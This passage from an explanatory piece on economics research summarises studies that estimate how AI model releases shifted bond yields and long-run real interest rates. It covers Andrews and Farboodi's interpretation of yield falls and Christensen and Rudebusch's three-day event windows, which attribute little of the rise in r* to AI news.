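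In their simple model, a fall of this size means that investors lowered their estimate of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or boundless plenty) by about 0.1 points. The second interpretation is hard to believe for the whole series. Thirty such reductions total about three percentage points, so investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 3%, unless something kept raising it between releases. Yet the low interest rates of 2022 suggest that investors thought such outcomes very unlikely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth, including Maresca's and one in which AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

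Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have nevertheless risen by about one percentage point since 2020, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*. In the 2023 model, an increase of that size would correspond to investors newly giving transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. To check whether AI caused the increase, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of the rate during three-day windows around AI model releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows, so the increase must have happened at other times. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of it, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their method could miss investors who changed their minds about AI gradually, by using it at work or watching companies spend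 money on it, because those changes needn't happen within a day or two of a release.
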